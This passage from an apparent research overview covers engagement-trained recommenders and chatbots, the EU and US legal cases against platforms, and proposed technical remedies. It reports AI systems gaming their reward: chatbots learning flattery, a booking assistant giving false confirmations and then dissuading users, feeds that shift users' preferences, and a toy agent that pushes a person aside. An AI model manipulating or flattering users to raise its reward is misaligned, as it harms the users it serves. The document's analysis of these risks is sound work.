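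Article 40 is more useful for detecting learned manipulation. Regulators can demand data and an explanation of how an algorithm works and was tested. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data to study serious risks. In principle, they could ask for logs or the results of old experiments. But researchers can't make a company run a new experiment, so if it never kept a holdout group, the best evidence may not exist.

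### TikTok, Meta and the present stage of the EU cases

The Commission has several open cases against large platforms under the DSA. At the latest reported stage, none of those about addictive design or recommendations had led to a final decision:

| Platform | Subject | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary finding of a breach, 6 February 2026 |
| TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Preliminary finding of a breach, 6 November 2026 |
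| Instagram and Facebook | Addictive design | Preliminary finding of a breach, 10 July 2026 |
| Instagram and Facebook | "Rabbit holes" | Investigation open, as of July 2026 |
| Shein | Points and other rewards for activity | Formal proceedings opened, February 2026 |

A preliminary finding is closer to a charge than a verdict. The company can read the Commission's file and reply in writing. If the Commission then confirms its view, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. According to Infobae, the November finding was the fifth against TikTok under the DSA, and the Commission had not yet fined the company. TikTok had settled an earlier case about advertising by making binding commitments.

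The February case concerned endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, and its tools for limiting screen time were too easy to dismiss. Any engagement team could calculate night-time use and how often people open the app from its logs.

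The European Commission made similar preliminary findings about Meta. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) adds that Meta disregarded information about how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use. This finding is more relevant to training on engagement than a complaint about autoplay is. The Commission wants Meta to make its recommender system less engagement-oriented.

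The November finding is about the algorithm itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more people interact with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Infobae reports that, in the Commission's view, the feed gives watch time more weight than users' choices, so pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change it. The Commission suggested that TikTok give more weight to stated preferences and stop using watch time as a signal for recommendations.

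TikTok rejects both findings. Its spokesperson called the February one "categorically false and entirely meritless" in a statement quoted in Computer Weekly's *European Commission*. In November, its spokesperson said the Commission had misrepresented how the platform works. Independent lawyers also have doubts, and Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis of the Meta finding as contestable. Part of the problem is that "addictive design" has no precise definition, as Isola (2026) acknowledges in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*.

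The Commission bases its views on internal company data, published research and interviews with experts. Its announcements give no figures from the internal data, so outsiders can't yet judge how strong the evidence is. The Commission also doesn't claim in them that any system learned to change its users to raise its reward. Ordinary supervised ranking could produce a feed that shows people more of what they watch, and the DSA doesn't distinguish it from a system that learned to change its users.

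### State laws in the United States

American states have mostly regulated particular features, which avoids the need to prove intent. New York's 2024 SAFE for Kids Act bars platforms from giving anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. A feed counts as addictive if it selects or ranks posts using data about the user or the user's device, with some exceptions. Nobody has to show that the feed harmed or manipulated a child. California passed a similar law, SB 976, the same year. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of it but blocked a rule about displaying like counts.

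Such laws are easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation, but they don't closely match the problem. They cover a harmless feed of football videos chosen from a teenager's viewing history, and they don't protect adults. They also don't cover a bandit algorithm that picks the wording of an exercise reminder, unless it is part of a social media feed.

Both states also regulate companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has a similar requirement about suicide. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also suggest a break at least every three hours. Neither law requires a company to check whether training on users' reactions has taught its chatbot to flatter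 them or make them feel guilty about leaving.

### The 2026 trials

In March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles decided the first of many lawsuits in California's courts over the design of social media. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M., said that using Instagram and YouTube from childhood had damaged her mental health. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial. Her lawyers argued that endless feeds, autoplay, notifications and algorithmic recommendations had kept her hooked. They focused on design partly because a federal law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

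The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million, half of it as punitive damages. Negligence depends on whether a company took reasonable care, so the plaintiff didn't have to prove that anyone meant to harm her. Punitive damages in California require malice, oppression or fraud, which the jury also found. Both companies disputed the verdict, and Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal.

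The verdict was about each product as a whole, so it doesn't establish how much the recommendation algorithms contributed or whether they had learned anything manipulative. The legal standard could still matter for learned behaviour, because if a company trains on engagement without testing the effect on users, a plaintiff can argue that a careful company would have tested it.

A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case brought by the state, mainly over whether Meta had misled the public about children's safety on its platforms, including the risk of sexual exploitation. Meta said it would appeal. In this kind of case, a company's public statements are also evidence, so a company takes a greater risk when it promises that a product serves its users' well-being if its own experiments suggest otherwise.

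## Changing the objective, the training or the choices allowed

A company that finds its product manipulating people can change what the training rewards, or take away the actions the manipulation relies on. Researchers have mostly studied changes to the reward, and mostly in simulations. Nearly every remedy reduces the engagement the company was trying to raise.

### Penalising changes in preferences

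In their 2022 paper on preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues propose that a company should predict how a new recommender would change its users before deploying it, and then train the recommender to avoid changes that look unsafe.

A transformer estimates a user's current preferences from records of the lists of items the user has seen and what they picked from each. A fixed formula, called the choice model, turns that estimate into a probability of picking each item on the next list. Training adjusts the transformer until these probabilities fit the choices users made.

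To test a new recommender, the software lets it propose a list to a simulated user, draws a choice from the choice model, updates the estimated preferences and repeats. After many runs, the company can see where its users' preferences would probably end up. The records come from older recommenders, so the predictions are more trustworthy if those recommenders varied a lot.

Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a good change. They pick two baselines that they consider fairly safe: the preferences a user started with, and the "natural" preferences the user would have developed if the recommender had shown random items. The new training objective is

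engagement + ν₁ × engagement under initial preferences + ν₂ × engagement under natural preferences

where ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. The second and third terms measure how much the same items would have appealed to the user with the baseline preferences. If a recommender turns a jazz fan into somebody who wants only true crime, it scores well on the first term and badly on the second.

They tested this on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. The users all started near the same direction, and they chose more predictably in some regions of the circle than in others. Predictable users gave the recommender more engagement, so there was a reason to move them. Ordinary RL drove them into one small region, and a recommender that maximised only immediate engagement did the same less strongly. The penalised version of RL gave all three terms equal weight:

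| Measure | Immediate engagement only | Ordinary RL | Penalised RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Engagement under initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Engagement under natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement was 30% lower than with ordinary RL. Few companies would accept such a loss voluntarily, given that Kuaishou fully deployed a system that raised daily users by only 0.2%. The higher sum is also weak evidence by itself, since the penalised recommender was trained to maximise it. The plots of users' preferences, which show users staying much closer to both baselines, are more convincing.

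Those recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, which would be risky with real people. When the researchers trained the penalised version on the transformer's predictions instead, it still scored 15.52. But the predictions overstated how well ordinary RL did, giving a sum of 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. They still ranked the two recommenders correctly, which is enough to choose between them but not to decide whether either is safe.

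In the two-state exercise app example, which message scores higher depends on the weights given to actual opens and to the opens expected if users had stayed in their initial, calm state. Always sending streak warnings produces 7.2 discounted actual opens, and always sending praise produces 5.0. If users had stayed calm, the figures would have been 4.0 and 5.0. With equal weights, warnings still score higher, by 11.2 to 10.0. Praise scores higher only if calm-state opens have more than 2.2 times the weight of actual opens.

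Even that may not be enough if the app can tell when somebody has become anxious, because it can then switch to praise, which a calm user would also have opened. Its second score then rises to 4.6, and the weight has to exceed 6.2. The penalty applies only to messages that would not have suited the original user, so it misses some of the harm when an anxious user gets ordinary messages.

The random baseline has a problem too, because it is only as safe as the options it draws from. If the app chose among its three messages at random, a third of the messages it sent would be warnings. Assuming that reminders, like praise, have no effect on anxiety, 87% of users would be anxious after 30 evenings, and that anxiety would count as natural.

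Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study a stricter objective, which is to keep preferences where they started. They represent a person's tastes and each item as arrows of length 1. The person's affinity for an item is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Seeing an item turns the person's arrow towards it if they like it and away from it if they don't:

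new preferences ∝ p + η(p·q)q

where p is the person's arrow, q is the item's, p·q is the affinity and η sets how easily tastes change.

In this model, the recommender can maximise affinity almost trivially by picking any item the person likes slightly and showing it repeatedly. If the affinity starts at 0.1 and η is 0.1, it reaches 0.74 after 25 showings and more than 0.99 after 50. A company would see the user become steadily more satisfied, though it had only taught the person to like whatever it happened to show.

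Dean and Morgenstern's alternative rewards the recommender for keeping the user's preferences, p, close to their starting point, so it chooses a mix of items whose effects on p cancel out. Suppose somebody likes jazz and rock equally. Playing only jazz shifts their taste toward jazz, and affinity approaches 1. Alternating the two keeps their tastes roughly in place but holds affinity at about 0.71. If the library contained music that matched their taste exactly, the company could keep their tastes stable and still get high affinity. The method works when the available items are varied enough. Dean and Morgenstern also give conditions under which a recommender can learn someone's initial preferences even though every recommendation changes them.

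These results are mathematical, and the study included no real listeners. The objective would also be wrong for many products. For example, a person who downloads an exercise app because she wants to start liking exercise would get an app that keeps her as she is.

### Ignoring reward that comes from changing the user

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) calculate the reward as if the system's actions had not affected whatever part of the user the designers want to protect, such as political beliefs. The system then gains nothing by changing that part. They use this method instead of penalising changes in the user. They call the protected part "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what it should be and that deliberate attempts to change it can easily damage it.

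In the exercise app, the delicate part is whether the user is calm or anxious. Warnings had an advantage because they made users anxious, and a path-specific objective leaves that change out of the calculation. The user is treated as staying calm, opening a warning with probability 0.4 and praise with probability 0.5 every evening, so praise scores higher, by 0.5 to 0.4 tonight and by 5.0 to 4.0 over the long run. The company gives up 31% of the opens that unrestricted RL would have collected.

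The designers have to decide what the user's state would have been otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do this:

- simulate a trusted policy, such as one that sends random messages, and use the states it would produce;
- write a rule for how the state usually changes by itself;
- hold the state fixed at its present value.

A small test shows how this differs from a rule against causing harm. An agent has to fetch an ice cream. The long route earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts, and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. Ordinary training produces an agent that pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. When the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent takes the long route, but if the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short one.

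That flexibility is useful when circumstances change, but it leaves a serious gap in a consumer product. A path-specific objective removes the incentive to make people anxious, but an app can still exploit people who are already anxious. It would not have stopped the chatbots that encouraged susceptible users' addictions, because those users were susceptible from the start and gave a thumbs-up within one or two replies.

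#### Why it needs a causal model

An experiment can measure the total effect of a warning. If the company sends some calm users one warning and others praise, then sends everybody praise the next evening, 58% of the warned users will open the second message, compared with 50% of the others. The company then knows the warning caused the extra eight points, but not how. Perhaps it made people anxious, or mentioned a training plan that they came back to read.

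The path-specific objective has to exclude the first effect and keep the second. To separate them, the company would need to know how often the same people would have opened the app if they had received the warning but stayed calm, which nobody can observe directly. Farquhar and colleagues explain that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify such effects. Identifying them requires a causal model, with assumptions that researchers can guarantee in a simulator but have to defend for real people. Somebody also has to measure the delicate state at least partly, and beliefs and moods are hard to measure.

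The method also depends on the delicate state being stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where readers become more interested in whatever they see. They treated readers' interests as delicate but let the recommender earn readers' loyalty. All three versions of the method slowed the change in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But interests kept changing, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat.

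The bandit that made people anxious without planning ahead has the same problem. When calm users open warnings with probability 0.55, warnings score higher than praise even if the calculation ignores anxiety.

#### Why not just shorten the horizon?

A shorter horizon is much easier to implement and gives the same answer in the original example, but it discards every later consequence, including the ones that protect users. Suppose a warning has a 0.55 probability of being opened and a 5% chance of making the user switch off notifications for good. Sending a calm user praise from tomorrow onwards is worth 4.5 discounted opens, so the expected loss is 0.05 × 4.5 = 0.225, far more than the 0.05 gained tonight. A system that counts only tonight's opens still sends the warning, whereas one with a path-specific objective can ignore anxiety but count the lost permission to send notifications, so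 it sends praise.

Carroll and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on changing preferences, add that it is often not obvious whether a system is short-sighted. As described earlier, retraining and A/B tests can optimise a system for later rewards even when its objective leaves them out.

### Rewarding something better

A company can also try to measure what it actually cares about. The exercise app could combine opens with whether people are still exercising after 90 days. In the earlier example, the warning scored 0.30 on both measures, the reminder 0.15 on opens and 0.45 on exercise, and praise 0.20 and 0.40. If opens get a share w of the total weight, the scores are

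- warning: 0.30
- reminder: 0.45 − 0.30w
- praise: 0.40 − 0.20w

The reminder scores highest when w is below one half, and the warning does when w is above it. At exactly one half, all three tie. A manager who adjusts the weight slightly can therefore switch every user from reminders to warnings, with no gradual shift between the two policies. Similarly, two modest changes to OpenAI's reward may have combined to favour flattery. Choosing the reminder also halves opens, from 30% to 15%.

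The 90-day result arrives too late for a bandit that learns every night. The bandit can instead predict it from early signs, such as how many workouts a person does in the first week, and update the prediction as more days pass. Researchers at Spotify have developed a similar bandit for podcast recommendations, which uses the first days of listening to estimate how much somebody will listen over about two months. This can fail if the new policy changes how the early signs relate to the 90-day result. Four workouts in the first week may predict a lasting habit when people choose to do them, but not when they do them to save a streak. Applying Thumbtack's check for reversed proxies to the predictions could detect this.

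Entertainment may have no measure equivalent to 90-day exercise, so companies survey users. YouTube has said that it asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and trains a model to predict how others would answer. This can distinguish videos people were glad they watched from those they merely finished. But few people answer surveys, those who do may not be typical, and the predictions become another proxy that training can exploit. An immediate survey also records a judgement the user might later revise, and it isn't clear which judgement should count. An anxious user may sincerely rate a streak warning as helpful because it saved the streak.

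Asking a week later whether the person regrets the time they spent would give them a chance to reflect. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make this kind of later judgement a condition rather than a reward. The system may pursue its estimate of the person's well-being only with policies that keep retrospective dissatisfaction below a set limit:

J(τ) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened to the person and the system over the period, J is how much the person objects to it at the end, and ε is the tolerance. By then, however, the system may have changed the person so that they don't object. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine this condition with others, including limits on manipulation and on conflict between a person's immediate wants and longer-term values. They sketch the mathematics but don't test it.

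*MTRec* (2025) tries to infer satisfaction from behaviour instead of using surveys. It models the user as a reinforcement learner who acts to maximise a hidden "mental reward" received after each item, and it estimates that reward from the user's actions. This may get more information from clicks than counting them does. But the method assumes that people act in ways that satisfy them. That assumption fails when somebody keeps eating potato chips they wish they could stop eating, so the method would tend to infer satisfaction from compulsive behaviour.

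Another approach is to add a second module whose objective opposes the first's. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender built from two bandits. One gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. The other gains a point when the user avoids content and loses one for prolonged use.

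The simulated users mixed habit with planning, in proportions the researchers varied, and a short session had a 50% chance of turning into a long one. When the recommender consisted of two engagement modules, most of the users for whom most content was addictive became "addicted", meaning they chose short-term rewards too often. Adding the opposing module reduced this, but over time many users left the platform completely. The best version trained each module on every interaction, including those the other had handled, and produced more users who alternated between social media and healthier activities.

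Livella and colleagues say that this version didn't sacrifice engagement, but their short paper gives no figures for the comparison. A recommender can also game the second module's reward in an obvious way, by showing people dull content so that they avoid it. In a real product, the second module would need a reward for helping people stop when they want to.

### Limiting what the system can do

The exercise app's designers could also delete the streak warning. The app would then send praise to calm users and lose the same 31% of opens as with the path-specific objective, but the designers wouldn't need a causal model. Deleting the warning also works when calm users open it with probability 0.55, a case in which the path-specific objective fails. But users who found the warning useful would lose it too.

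A cap on frequency, such as one warning per person a week, is a milder version. If anxiety is permanent, the cap only slows the harm, since ten warnings make as many people anxious over ten weeks as over ten evenings. Caps work much better if people recover. If an anxious user has a 10% chance of becoming calm again each evening, daily warnings keep about two-thirds of users anxious, while weekly warnings keep about a quarter anxious on average. A fixed cap is cruder than the burden penalty in HeartSteps, which adjusts to how many suggestions a person has had recently, but the app can't learn to exceed a fixed cap to get more reward.

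#### Approved messages and free text

A bandit limited to three approved messages can learn only when to send each one and to whom, and no amount of training lets it produce a new one. Staff can read all three before launch, remove any that are false or cruel, and run an experiment on the rest.

A list of approved messages can still be unsafe. In the diabetes study, people wrote the message that compared patients with a group that didn't exist. Reviewers also tend to judge messages one at a time, and a warning that is harmless once may be harmful ten evenings in a row. Choosing one of three messages each evening for ten evenings gives 59,049 possible sequences, too many to review one by one, so a company needs rules about repetition as well as a list.

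Letting a chatbot write its own replies removes the main protection, because nobody can review more than a tiny fraction of the possible messages. Even if each of 20 words had only 100 plausible options, there would be 10⁴⁰ of them. Training can then produce new claims and new kinds of pressure, as well as new timing. For instance, after filtering stopped Williams and colleagues' booking assistant from giving false confirmations, it learned to talk people out of their trips.

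A company can keep some of the advantages of both by having a language model draft a few hundred messages, having people approve the good ones, and letting the bandit choose only from those. This suits notifications but would work poorly for a chatbot, because a conversation needs replies that nobody has prepared.

#### Less data and more control

Removing data about who is anxious or how long each person has used the app makes targeting harder, but it doesn't make the app's chosen action any kinder. In the earlier example, ignoring account age would cut opens per message from 0.39 to 0.30, a loss of 23%. The streak warning was the best single message for getting opens, so the app would send it to everybody, including new users who had been getting praise.

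It may not prevent targeting for long, either, since latent bandits and chatbots can pick up clues from users' responses.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that people should be able to see, correct and delete what a system has learned about them, and to override it. Such controls help people who know what they want to change, but are less useful against a strategy that people don't notice. The tiny share of TikTok users who choose a feed without profiling also suggests that few people look for these controls. An exercise app could ask every user after a month which kinds of message to stop sending, instead of hiding the choice in a settings page.

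### Whether people want to be changed

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to both the preference-shift penalty and path-specific objectives because some people welcome the changes a recommender causes. They argue that separating welcome changes from unwelcome ones requires learning people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may have a guilty pleasure they wish they didn't like, or dislike mushrooms but wish they liked them.

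The penalty on preference shifts would penalise a recommender that gradually taught this person to enjoy mushrooms, and a path-specific objective wouldn't reward it. The two-state example has the same problem, since designers who see only its numbers can't tell anxiety from an exercise habit, so they can't penalise one while encouraging the other.

People also care about how their preferences change. Someone may want to become more interested in politics by reading good arguments rather than by getting angry every evening. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call such wishes "preference-change preferences" and distinguish permissible change from manipulation.

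Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender able to predict how an item would change somebody should ask for consent before showing it, a little like a film classification that warns people about the contents before they watch. It could also show users what it has inferred about them. Somebody listed as liking 1970s musicals could then confirm this or explain that they were only watching them one weekend.

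They acknowledge that a system could get around their proposal by changing people's meta-preferences first and then getting their genuine consent. They don't know how easy that would be. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, since walking past a burger restaurant may change what somebody wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. Consent also requires a good prediction of how each item will affect each person, and people asked for consent before every video would soon click without reading.

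Supporters of the other methods have several replies. Carroll and colleagues (2022) describe their safe shifts as deliberately incomplete. They treat a large departure from those shifts as a reason to investigate, so a person can still decide that the change is welcome. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately avoid deciding which preferences are desirable. Their method only stops the system from gaining by steering people, who can still change as a side effect of getting good service. Kanwal and Tran, by contrast, side with Ashton and Franklin and build meta-preferences into the limits on what a system may do.

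Ashton and Franklin seem right that nobody can sort good preference shifts from bad ones by causal analysis alone. But some remedies don't need that distinction. A company can remove a false message without knowing which preferences its users would like to have. If the product has a clear purpose, the company can also ask users at the start how they want it to influence them. Diana can tell her exercise app that she wants it to push her when she is tired, and set a date to reconsider. The objection is hardest to answer for general feeds, where people seldom arrive with a goal and the possible changes are too varied to list in advance.

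### What personalisation is worth

Restricting personalisation also takes away things that people value. A beginner and an experienced runner need different training plans, and a doctor and a patient need different explanations of the same illness. Gârbacea cites a gain of 15–30% for personalised language models over ordinary ones on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text. She argues that training on everyone's averaged preferences serves minorities badly and can itself be manipulative, because it pushes people towards the same norms. The claim about manipulation is weaker, because a system that treats everybody alike can't single out the few users who reward harmful advice.

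Her solution is "bounded personalization", in which facts and safety rules are the same for everybody, sensitive subjects and vulnerable people get extra safeguards, and a system may freely adapt its style, tone, length and level of detail. This is a sensible way to stop a chatbot from telling people whatever they already believe. But tone probably needs extra safeguards too. Most of what Meta's chatbot learned from hearts was a change of tone, and flattery can do harm without saying anything false.

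In the exercise app, the benefit of personalisation depends on which messages are allowed. When streak warnings are allowed, adapting to new and long-standing users raises opens from 0.30 to 0.39 per message. Without them, the best policy sends praise to new users and reminders to long-standing ones, and raises opens only from 0.20 to 0.21. Nearly all the apparent value of personalisation came from finding the people who respond to warnings. Removing the warnings would hurt those people only if the warnings helped them exercise, so the company should compare exercise after 90 days within each group before deciding whether to keep them.
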